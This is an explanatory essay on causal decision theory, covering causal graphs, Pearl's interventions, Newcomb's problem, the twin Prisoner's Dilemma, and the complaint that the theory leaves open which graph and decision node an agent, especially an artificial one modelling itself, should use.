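# Underspecification in causal decision theory: choosing the causal graph and the intervention when the agent models itself

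## How causal decision theory uses a causal graph

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number representing how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility when the act is treated as evidence about the outcome. The two theories agree on most everyday choices but disagree when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not help cause. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem.

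The philosophers who founded CDT stated it without diagrams. A later version, which goes back to Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), uses the causal graphs with which statisticians predict the effects of a drug or a policy. Someone draws a graph of the situation, marks one variable as the decision node, and works out what would follow from setting that variable to each option in turn. Once the graph and the decision node are chosen, the rest is arithmetic, but Soares and Fallenstein complained in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that the theory is "underspecified" about how to choose them.

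### Variables, arrows and the Markov condition

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as whether it rains, which season it is, or how many boxes someone takes. In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. No chain of arrows leads back to the variable where it began. A variable without parents is exogenous, which means that any causes it has are outside the model.

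The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on her way to work and to give her a migraine, but bananas have no effect on migraines. The graph has three variables, K for the deficiency, B for the banana and M for the migraine, with one arrow from K to B and another from K to M. K is therefore a common cause of B and M, which makes them correlate. Cheryl has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1.

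An arrow is "direct" only relative to the variables chosen for the graph. If we add a variable for the brain state through which the deficiency leads Cheryl to eat the banana, the single arrow from K to B becomes a chain of two. Leaving out an arrow is also a causal assumption. Whoever draws Cheryl's graph with no arrow between B and M assumes that bananas don't cause migraines and, by the usual convention, that B and M share no cause besides K.

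What ties the arrows to probabilities is the causal Markov condition. In words: once one knows the values of a variable's parents, nothing further about the other variables helps to predict it, except for its own descendants. If Cheryl's doctor already knows that she has the deficiency, then news of the banana is useless for predicting the migraine. K "screens off" B from M, which means that the two correlated variables become independent once one takes K into account. It follows that the probability of any full combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

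P(k, b, m) = P(k) · P(b | k) · P(m | k)

The condition can fail when variables overlap in meaning, because they may then correlate without any causal link between them. It can also fail when the model records a common cause too coarsely (as "high" or "low", say, when the exact level matters), because the recorded variable will not completely screen off the effects from each other. Probabilities alone also do not determine which graph is right. If X and Z correlate, and Y screens them off from each other, the graph could be a chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain backwards, or one in which Y is a common cause of both. If the order of events in time is known, there are no hidden common causes, and a few technical conditions hold, only one graph fits. Without knowledge of the order, someone has to supply the arrows as an extra input.

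### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on a variable means learning its value and revising one's other beliefs accordingly. Intervening on it, written do(X = x), means setting its value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl, in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but turning it on oneself doesn't justify either inference.

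Pearl's rule for calculating the effect of do(X = x) is short. Start from the product of conditional probabilities, delete the factor for X, and leave the other factors alone, putting in x wherever X appears as a parent. For variables X₁ to Xₙ and an intervention on Xⱼ:

P(all the other variables | do(Xⱼ = x)) = the product, over every i except j, of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

This formula is called truncated factorisation. On the graph, it amounts to erasing the arrows into X and keeping the arrows out of it.

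In Cheryl's case, conditioning and intervening give different probabilities for a migraine. If she learns that she has eaten a banana, her probability for the deficiency rises from 0.2 to about 0.69 (0.18 divided by 0.26), and her probability for a migraine is then about 0.65. If she learns that she has not eaten one, her probability for a migraine is about 0.12. Under an intervention, the factor P(b | k) drops out and P(k) · P(m | k) remains. The probability of a migraine is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whether or not she is made to eat a banana.

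Some papers, such as *A Causal Modeling Perspective on Decision Theory* (Sjölander, 2026), write the same thing with equations. Each variable is a function of its parents and of a random term for everything the model omits. An intervention deletes the equation for one variable and replaces that variable with a constant in all the other equations. This makes it easy to see that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

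The rule depends on an assumption that does not follow from probability theory, which Pearl calls autonomy. Under autonomy, each variable responds to its parents through its own mechanism, and one can override a single mechanism without disturbing the rest. A randomised drug trial is designed to meet that assumption. A coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it as they normally would, but the drug works in the body as before. Applying the rule requires knowing which factor belongs to which mechanism, so do(X = x) has no meaning for a table of probabilities without a graph.

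### The two formulas

Write a for an act, o for an outcome and U(o) for the outcome's utility. The two theories then maximise different sums:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

CDT: choose the act a with the highest Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, isolate the difference by adding a hidden state s, something the agent cannot observe that may influence both the act and the outcome. The probabilities in the two sums become:

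EDT: P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) · P(s)

The formulas for EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. An EDT agent updates its belief about the hidden state on the act it is considering, while a CDT agent does not. The theories can therefore conflict only if the act is evidence about some state that it does not affect.

CDT and EDT also require different information. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that one could apply EDT by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they saw, what they did and how they fared. Such records alone, however many there are, don't provide the causal probabilities that CDT requires.

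Suppose Cheryl values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. Under EDT, eating the banana scores about −12 and abstaining about −2.4, so she should abstain. Under CDT, eating scores −4.2 and abstaining −5.2, so she should eat. Most people side with CDT here, because the banana is a harmless pleasure and skipping it doesn't prevent a migraine. *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021) describes similar absurdities, in which patients avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely and people tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

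A defender of EDT can reply that if people with the deficiency eat more bananas, then eating one is evidence of the deficiency, whatever causes what, and it would be odd to ignore that evidence. Glymour and Meek thought that much of the dispute was misplaced. On their account, it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about, which are different propositions with different probabilities.

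### Newcomb's problem

Cheryl's case makes EDT look bad. The most famous case in the field makes many people doubt CDT instead.

A predictor, meaning anyone or anything whose behaviour depends on a forecast of what the agent will do, examines a person and then prepares two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecasts that the person will take only that box, and nothing if it forecasts that the person will take both. The person then chooses, knowing all this and that the forecasts are correct for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and 99% of people who take both.

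| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that utility is proportional to money. For EDT, the relevant probabilities are those of the forecast given the choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it if the predictor were much less accurate. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one-boxing scores higher at any accuracy above 0.5005.

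For CDT one needs the graph. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) the person's predisposition is a common cause: one arrow runs from it to the act, and another path runs from it through the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. The act and the contents together determine the payoff. Here the decision node is the act variable, the variable for the agent's outward behaviour. Setting it erases the arrow from the predisposition, and with it the correlation between the act and the money. Let p be the person's probability, before conditioning on either choice, that the million is in the box:

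- One box: $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever p is. A person who is nearly sure of having been classified as a two-boxer might have p = 0.01 and compare $10,000 with $11,000, while a more optimistic person with p = 0.99 compares $990,000 with $991,000.

The EDT calculation depends on the 99% figure holding for this particular person, given everything he or she knows. Neal discusses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy student faces a 99% accurate predictor that asked only whether she studied philosophy. Her classmates are all scornful two-boxers. She can work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty, so her choice gives her no new evidence about its contents, and even EDT favours taking both boxes.

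Where the 99% does apply, the argument for one-boxing is that most one-boxers leave rich and most two-boxers do not. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, because the money was in place before anyone chose and every one-boxer leaves behind $1,000 they could have taken. The dispute remains unsettled. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes, 21.3% favoured one, and nearly half favoured neither.

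### The Prisoner's Dilemma between twins

No one needs to forecast anything for the same conflict to arise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein consider a single round between two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is identical. The first number in each cell goes to the row player:

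| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither player's act causes the other's, so the graph has no arrow between the two act variables, and intervening on one does not change the other. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, CDT assigns cooperation an expected utility of 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p and defection 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defection is better by 1 for every p, just as two-boxing was better by $1,000. Both agents reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

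Under EDT, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the twin cooperates, so cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 1. Cooperating can still score higher when the likeness is imperfect. If the other player matches one's own act 90% of the time, the scores are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating scores higher as long as the chance of a match exceeds 75%.

Many decision theorists accept CDT's verdict, since each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein don't accept it because, in their view, the calculation holds one agent's act constant while varying the other's. That is impossible for identical deterministic agents, whose acts must logically match even though they have no causal link. The textbook chapter *Intervention* treats a similar pair of human twins more conventionally, with a shared character as the common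 cause of both acts. That graph explains the correlation but doesn't change CDT's advice, because the intervention removes the arrow from character to act.

### Causal decision theory without graphs

The founders of CDT reached these verdicts by other means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes. Following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper replaced the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of the counterfactual conditional "if I were to do A, then S would be the case." In Newcomb's problem, the probability of "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is the probability that the million is there. Such conditionals are awkward when chance is involved, since there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. Brian Skyrms avoided them by calculating an act's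 expected utility under each full specification K of the factors outside the agent's influence, then averaging the results using the unconditional probabilities of the Ks. For David Lewis, each K is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the outcomes that matter to the agent do and do not depend causally on its present acts. His formula is the sum of P(K) · U(K and A) over all the Ks.

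The hidden state s in the graph-based formula plays the same role as Skyrms's K, and in ordinary cases all these versions agree. In his work on counterfactuals, Lewis proposed imaging, a way of supposing that an act occurs by moving the probability of each possible world to the closest world where the act occurs. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, proves that in causal models without cycles, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. Pearl still prefers graphs because judgements of which world is "closest" may vary from person to person, whereas a causal model encodes how variables interact. But people can also disagree about which arrows to draw, and two causal decision theorists who would draw different graphs of a problem will, in Lewis's terms, give credence to different dependency hypotheses.

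## What the theory leaves open

When two causal decision theorists draw different graphs of the same problem, CDT's formula does not settle which of them is right. The complaint that CDT is underspecified turns this observation into an argument:

1. CDT has a verdict on a problem only relative to a causal graph with a marked decision node.
2. CDT contains no rule for choosing the graph or the node.
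3. On some problems, different choices are equally acceptable but lead to different verdicts.
4. On those problems, therefore, CDT alone has no verdict.

Few dispute that CDT needs a graph. *Functional Decision Theory* describes CDT's input as a probability distribution and a graph giving the direction of causation behind the distribution's correlations. Going back to the versions without graphs doesn't help much. Skyrms's formula needs a list of the factors outside the agent's influence, and *Rational Decision Theory*, a dissertation on his theory, answers critics who disliked having to judge causal independence before they could calculate anything. *Diagnostic Preliminaries to Applying a Decision Theory* (2014) claims more broadly that no decision theory can deliver a verdict until its user makes assumptions about the "degrees of freedom" in the situation, roughly the things that could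 still vary when the agent chooses.

The contentious claim is that equally acceptable choices of graph and intervention can lead to different verdicts, though they often lead to the same one. If we add to Cheryl's graph the brain state that links her deficiency to the banana, the result of an intervention is the same and CDT still favours eating. And if one of two graphs is false, a bad verdict from it is not a fault in CDT. The argument therefore depends on cases in which the facts do not determine a single graph and a single node to intervene on.

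### Transistors, several machines and an overheating computer

Soares and Fallenstein, writing about artificial agents, look for such cases inside the agent. Pearl's version of CDT requires a graph in which a single node represents the agent's act. An accurate description of a computer has no such node, only transistors switching on and off, just as an accurate description of a person has neurons firing. Someone has to choose which of these events count as the act.

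Soares and Fallenstein accept that one can probably draw such a boundary, and that ignoring the parts may be good enough in practice. They expect more trouble when it is unclear where the agent stops and its environment begins, for example when an agent distributes itself across several machines. Its act might then be the output of one machine or of all of them together. If the act is one machine's output, the other machines belong to the environment, and intervening on the act can change them only if an arrow leads from it to them.

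Their last example is an agent that might overheat, where some acts require more computation than others. They doubt that a model without the transistors can account for the heat. They think graphs could probably represent such problems but say it is "not yet obvious how to do so".

Suppose a computer must choose between an elaborate plan worth 10 and a simple plan worth 8. The computation that leads to the elaborate plan overheats the hardware half the time, doing damage worth 6, while the computation that leads to the simple plan never does. One possible causal graph has a single variable for the whole episode of computing and announcing a plan, with an arrow from it to the heat. On this graph, the elaborate plan has an expected value of 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 and the simple plan has an expected value of 8, so the computer should choose the simple plan.

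A more detailed graph has separate variables for the computation and the output. The computation causes both the output and the heat, and the output has no effect on the heat. If the output is the decision node, setting it removes the arrow from the computation to the output. The probability of overheating, h, is then the same for both plans. The elaborate plan scores 10 − 6h and the other scores 8 − 6h, so the elaborate plan is now better by 2. This is the two-boxer's reasoning in Newcomb's problem, applied to hardware that has either overheated or not by the time the plan comes out.

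The argument depends on cases like this one, where both graphs are accurate and an engineer who knew everything about the machine would have no reason to call either false.

### Variables and arrows, the node, and the operation

The overheating computer runs together several choices that are easier to assess separately.

CDT leaves open which variables and arrows belong in the graph. Part of the difficulty in choosing them is ordinary ignorance about the world. Cheryl cannot detect her deficiency, so she can record only how often she eats bananas and how often she gets migraines. Her records fit the graph in which the deficiency causes both, but they fit equally well a graph without the deficiency, in which eating bananas raises the probability of migraines from 0.12 to 0.65. With the same utilities as before, CDT favours eating on the original graph, where the expected utility is −4.2 for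 eating and −5.2 for abstaining. On the rival graph it favours abstaining, where the expected utility is about −2.4 for abstaining and −12.1 for eating.

Neither Cheryl nor anyone else could settle some other disagreements about arrows by keeping better records. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* draws the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins twice, once for causal decision theory and once for functional decision theory, in which the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure. A footnote mentions a further possibility, that each twin's policy causes the other's. The paper sets this aside to model the world from one agent's point of view. It would also produce a cycle, which the usual causal graphs do not allow. The people who draw these different graphs agree on what the twins are made of and what they will do.

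Two people can agree on every variable and arrow in a causal graph and still choose different variables as the decision node. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, setting the act makes two-boxing better by $1,000. Suppose instead that we set the predisposition, that it fully determines the act, and that the forecast matches it 99% of the time. This intervention leaves the arrow from the predisposition to the forecast in place, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. Other candidates for the decision node include the agent's intention and its decision rule.

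Once the graph and the node are fixed, CDT's formula calls for do(a), a technical operation on the graph. The theory leaves open whether a real choice corresponds to that operation. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, points out that attending to the causal details of a problem does not by itself yield the verdicts that causal decision theorists want. Getting those verdicts also requires assuming that an agent who makes a genuine choice must regard herself as intervening, which is a substantial claim about choice. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, start from models that map acts to outcomes without further causal assumptions, and ask which assumptions, especially about symmetry, would justify treating an act as an intervention.

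People who agree that choices are interventions can still model them in ways that give the agent different options. On Pearl's approach, a smoker compares do(smoke) with do(don't smoke). Glymour and Meek instead add a variable for the intervention and condition on its value. Stern notes that this variable has an extra value for not intervening, which leaves the smoking to its usual causes, so the smoker has three options. He welcomes the third option because people sometimes seem to choose between deciding and letting things take their course.

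The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* proposes dropping do(a). It treats Newcomb's problem as uncertainty between two causal models with the same graph. The opaque box certainly contains the million in one model and is certainly empty in the other. Within each model, ordinary conditioning on the act makes two-boxing better by $1,000, so two-boxing is also better by $1,000 in any weighted average of the two. This is close to what Lewis and Skyrms proposed. The post's approach reaches CDT's usual verdict only because the modeller has specified the box's contents in each model.

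### Whether rival theories need less

An obvious reply is that it is unfair to single out CDT, because every decision theory needs a model of the situation. Soares and Fallenstein themselves supply much of the evidence for this reply. Applying EDT requires a list of the possible acts and, for each act, a proposition that the agent performs it. In a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate model assigns probability zero to every act but one, so probabilities conditional on any of the other acts are undefined.

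A little randomness does not necessarily help. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a bad option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Taking the best option is then evidence that the agent's circuits are damaged, so if it follows EDT, it may reject that option.

EDT also leaves open a choice that CDT does not. Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly and observe the results, and they found two natural extensions of EDT but only one of CDT. The two extensions of EDT differ in whether the agent treats only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state of the world.

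Soares and Fallenstein prefer updateless decision theory, in which an agent selects a policy by considering what would follow if its algorithm produced that policy. But they call the graphical version of this theory underspecified too, and think its graph would be significantly harder to construct than CDT's.

So the charge is a poor reason to abandon CDT for one of these theories, but that doesn't mean they all leave equally much open. Suppose that the overheating computer's output reveals which computation produced it. Under EDT, the elaborate plan scores 7 and the simple plan 8 whether one conditions on the computation, the output or both, because the output is evidence of the heat even though it doesn't cause it. CDT's verdict depends on whether the heat is an effect of the act or of something that came before it, but a user of EDT doesn't have to decide this.

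### Modelling as a separate task

Another reply is that CDT is only a theory of how to choose an act, and that choosing a model is a separate task. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock has defended a view of this sort under the name "causal decision metatheory". Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, summarises it as the thesis that anyone who tackles a decision problem should use causal models to make explicit both their assumptions about the problem's causal structure and the question they are asking.

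This division of labour has much in its favour. A doctor can't learn from probability theory how common a disease is, and nobody thinks the theory defective for that. Explicit models also expose disagreements that a verbal description can hide. Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as informal aids whose formal status is unclear, and would replace them with systems of equations. If two people reach different verdicts about Newcomb's problem, it is useful to discover that one was intervening on the act and the other on the predisposition, although writing down the equations doesn't settle which of them to use.

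There are established ways to choose at least the arrows of a causal graph. A randomised trial can reveal whether a drug works, and Cheryl could toss a coin each day to decide whether to eat a banana. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, instead uses the agent's preferences. He gives axioms under which those preferences correspond to exactly one causal graph, with arrows from what the agent treats as a cause to what it treats as its effect. This makes precise what it is to act as if one thing causes another. It is less useful to someone who wants advice, because an agent that does not yet know what to prefer cannot derive the graph from its preferences. The result also assumes that the variables have already been chosen.

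The division of labour is least convincing where the agent models itself. No experiment could show whether the overheating computer's act is its output or the whole episode of computing, because the two graphs make the same predictions about everything an observer could measure. They differ in what counts as the computer's choice. Hitchcock's formulation allows for this by requiring the modeller to state "the question that we are asking". But if one graph answers "Which output would be best, given whatever computing has gone on?" and the other answers "Which episode of computing and output would be best?", the computer still needs to know which question to ask. One would expect a theory of rational choice to offer some guidance on this.

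The seriousness of the omission depends on what one wants from the theory. A person with a decision to make can usually supply a sensible model. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of a world and of one agent within it and identifies the best act available to that agent, without help from a human modeller. CDT lacks a large part of such a procedure. But even they assume that someone has already listed the agent's possible acts and specified what counts as an observation, and they say that identifying these is beyond the scope of their paper.

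### Averaging over graphs

An agent that is unsure which graph is right might not have to pick one. It can assign a probability to each and average. Stern builds his "interventionist decision theory" this way. He replaces Lewis's dependency hypotheses, which are too detailed for any human being to think about, with causal hypotheses. Each causal hypothesis K consists of a graph and a distribution of objective chances that satisfies the causal Markov condition for that graph. (An agent with two graphs in mind, and two possible distributions for each, has four hypotheses to consider.) In the notation used above, the agent should choose the act a with the highest

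Σ_K P(K) · Σₒ P(o | do(a), K) · U(o)

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) derives essentially the same rule from axioms about preference. It adapts Leonard Savage's theorem that an agent with suitably consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of subjective probabilities. In the adapted version, the agent also chooses as if it had a probability for each of several causal models.

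The rule works well for Cheryl. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.2 to the graph in which bananas cause migraines and 0.8 to the one in which the deficiency causes both:

- Eat: 0.8 × (−4.2) + 0.2 × (−12.1) ≈ −5.8
- Abstain: 0.8 × (−5.2) + 0.2 × (−2.4) ≈ −4.6

An agent who assigns probability 0.2 to the graph in which bananas cause migraines should abstain from bananas, although she thinks they are probably harmless. Eating them is better only if that probability is below about 9%. The two graphs give different predictions about whether she would get more migraines on banana days if she chose those days at random. Her probability is therefore for a factual claim, and she could gather evidence for or against it.

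The weights need to stay the same for every act. *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* illustrates a danger that Stern identified. An agent knows that an intervention to smoke has no effect on some outcome, but is unsure of the chances. On one hypothesis the intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other each has a chance of 0.1. The agent finds the two hypotheses equally likely, so its probability for the outcome is 0.5. Conditioning on the intervention makes the first hypothesis more likely and raises the probability of the outcome to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that used this figure would be acting on a correlation with no causal basis, which CDT was supposed to prevent. Stern avoids the problem by using P(K) as the weight instead of P(K | do(a)), and Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues' rule does the same.

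An agent can average over candidate causal graphs only after most of the modelling is done. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues assume that all the candidate graphs share one set of variables and that the agent can intervene on only one of them, whose values are the agent's possible acts. They also fix the level of detail, so a model that includes striking a match and the fire it causes can't also include the chemistry in between. They need a further axiom, that choosing corresponds to intervening on a variable in the true model. The agent can then be unsure only about the arrows and the probabilities. Stern also takes the list of candidate graphs as given and sets aside which ones an agent ought to consider.

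Averaging over the two graphs of the overheating computer doesn't settle which plan is better, because the result depends on weights that can't be read as probabilities. Let w be the weight on the graph that treats computing and output as one variable. The simple plan is better by 1 on that graph, and the elaborate plan is better by 2 on the more detailed one. The elaborate plan's average advantage is therefore 2(1 − w) − w = 2 − 3w, so it is the better choice if w is below two thirds and the worse one if w is above. But w and 1 − w can't be the probabilities of the two graphs, because the computer could be certain that both are accurate, and probabilities that sum to 1 only make sense for hypotheses that exclude each other.

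Stern makes the related point that a graph with few variables is compatible with many richer ones that fill in the intermediate steps. He therefore treats it as a disjunction of those graphs, true if any one of them is true. He means this to reassure us that an agent can reason with a small model without denying that the world is more complicated. This treatment works for Cheryl's brain state, where the extra detail lies outside the decision node. In the computer's case, the extra detail splits the decision node itself, so someone has to specify which part the agent sets.

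One could reinterpret w as the agent's confidence that a particular graph is the right one for making decisions. An agent can coherently be unsure about this, but the uncertainty is about rationality, not about the computer, and neither Stern's argument nor the theorem shows how to weigh it. Another suggestion is to always use the most detailed graph available. But a sufficiently detailed graph has variables only for transistors and none for the act, so we still have to decide which transistors the agent sets when it chooses a plan.

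## Which variable stands for the choice

When someone in Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box, a chain of events leads up to the choice, and CDT could set any link in that chain. At least five variables are candidates for the decision node:

- The act variable, here how many boxes the person picks up.
- The intention variable, the mental state that causes the act. Someone can intend to take one box and fumble.
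- The physical state of the decision-making machinery, meaning the brain or circuitry that turns what the agent perceives into what it does.
- The decision rule, the mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. It covers observations the agent never actually makes, and two machines built from different materials can follow the same rule.
- The output of the agent's algorithm on a given input. An act belongs to one body, but an algorithm has the same output on every machine that runs it correctly.

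In most decisions, it makes no difference which of these variables CDT sets, because the agent cares only about the effects of the act. It matters when something else the agent cares about also depends on one of the variables. For example, a predictor that scans brains responds to the machinery before the agent acts.

### Acts, innards and algorithms

In the blog post *Decision theory*, Salamon (2009) compares three designs for an agent that evaluates its options by Pearl's method, each setting a different node.

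An agent of the first design intervenes on the variable for its act. Its graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow between the act and the forecast, so the agent takes both boxes. Salamon identifies this design with ordinary CDT.

An agent of the second design sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its movements. One arrow runs from the innards to the act, and another runs from the innards to the forecast because the predictor has scanned the agent's brain. If the agent's innards were the kind that lead to one-boxing, the million would be in the box, so this agent takes one box.

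The third design follows Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The agent sets the output of an abstract computation, and arrows run from that output to the agent's act, the predictor's forecast and the acts of any other agent that runs the same computation. This agent also one-boxes.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a player who cannot scan anyone, the agent that sets its innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate, but the agent that sets its algorithm's output cooperates if it thinks the other player is likely enough to be running the same algorithm.

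A reply in the comments on Salamon's post points out that, whichever node an agent sets, once it has taken its information into account it must treat that node as uncorrelated with everything the node does not affect. An agent that sets its innards must therefore treat them as uncorrelated with another player's innards, even if both came off the same production line. Another commenter imagines a predictor that looks only at a coloured dot on each person's forehead, where the dot's colour has always matched the person's choice. The commenter expects all three designs to take both boxes, since none of the three nodes affects the dot.

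If the agent sets its innards, the verdict also depends on when it sets them. Suppose the predictor scans a person's brain on Monday and the person chooses on Tuesday. Monday's brain state causes both the forecast and Tuesday's brain state. Setting Monday's state favours one-boxing, but setting Tuesday's state doesn't change the forecast and makes two-boxing better by $1,000, just as setting the act does. Salamon's graph has one variable for both days, so it can't distinguish between these two interventions.

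### Decision rules as variables

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, puts these candidates into one graph more systematically. Each ordinary variable V gets an extra parent called its mechanism, written Ṽ, whose value is the whole conditional distribution of V given its other parents. In Cheryl's case, the mechanism of the migraine variable would hold the chances of a migraine with and without the deficiency, 0.9 and 0.1. Ordinary causal graphs treat such numbers as fixed, but a mechanised graph treats them as variables, so one mechanism can depend on another.

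The mechanism of the act variable D is the agent's decision rule, D̃. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from D̃ to D and to the mechanism of the prediction P, and a third arrow runs from that mechanism to P. The decision rule replaces the vaguer "predisposition" in the usual graph, and all the arrows stand for ordinary physical causation.

Setting the act, do(D), removes the arrow from D̃ to D, and two-boxing is then better by $1,000, as before. Setting the rule, do(D̃), keeps both arrows from D̃, and one-boxing is better by $979,000, as it was for setting the predisposition. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing if the intervention is on the act and one-boxing if it is on the rule, although both calculations use the same graph and the same notion of causation.

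Both effects are measurable in principle. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experimenters assign acts to people facing the problem, in a way the predictor cannot foresee. The people assigned both boxes would average $1,000 more than those assigned one. In a second trial, the experimenters assign decision rules instead. If they do this before the predictor examines anyone, the people with the one-boxing rule would average $979,000 more than those with the two-boxing rule. Both results would be correct, but a person standing in front of the boxes could not work out from them which trial is relevant.

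### Transparent boxes

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor puts it there if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box after seeing the million. The graph needs another arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent now observes the result of the prediction.

A decision rule must now cover two possible observations, which makes four rules. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent would respond to a full box, their expected payoffs before the agent looks are:

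| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

If the intervention is on the act, a CDT agent that sees the million compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. One that sees an empty box compares $0 with $1,000 and also takes both. EDT gives the same answer here, because once the agent has seen the box's contents, its act is no longer evidence about them.

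Setting the rule is not enough to change this verdict. Suppose the agent sees the million, conditions on having seen it, and then compares the four rules. The two rules that say to take one box when the million is there now score $1,000,000, and the two that say to take both score $1,001,000. The rule can affect the contents of the box only through the forecast, and conditioning on the contents blocks that path. To reach the one-boxing verdict, the agent must also compare the rules by the probabilities it had before looking, as in the table. Decision theorists call this being "updateless".

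MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observations gets different answers by setting the rule and by setting the act. But for CDT, the original Newcomb's problem seems to be one. The agent observes nothing relevant, and setting the rule instead of the act is enough to change the answer. In the transparent version, the answer changes only if the agent also stops conditioning on what it observes.

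The argument for making both changes appeals to commitments. Before looking, followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box if they see the million, since this raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act does equally well without the commitment. But an agent looking at the million knows that any benefit from the commitment has already come, and that it gains nothing by leaving the other $1,000. To one-box, it has to rely on probabilities that it knows are out of date.

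The predictor's exact task also matters. If it must forecast what the agent will do, rather than what the agent would do upon seeing the million, it will be wrong about any agent that takes one box only when the million is missing, which contradicts the stipulation that it is reliable. If it forecasts one box, it supplies the million and the agent takes both. If it forecasts both, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes one. The causal graph would contain a cycle, because the forecast and the act would each depend on the other.

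The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids this problem by excluding agents with such rules by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make every accurate prediction depend on the agent's rule instead of its act. Arrows then run from the rule to both the forecast and the act, and from the forecast to the act, so the graph has no cycle. This makes the contrary agent predictable. The predictor correctly forecasts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets nothing.

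This is a good reason to include the decision rule in the graph, but not to intervene on the rule, since someone who intervenes on the act can use the same graph.

### What an agent's options are

Philosophers have approached the choice of node by asking what an agent's options are. The conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026) still describes work on this question as scarce. The main positions in the literature correspond roughly to the intention variable, the act variable, and something that is neither.

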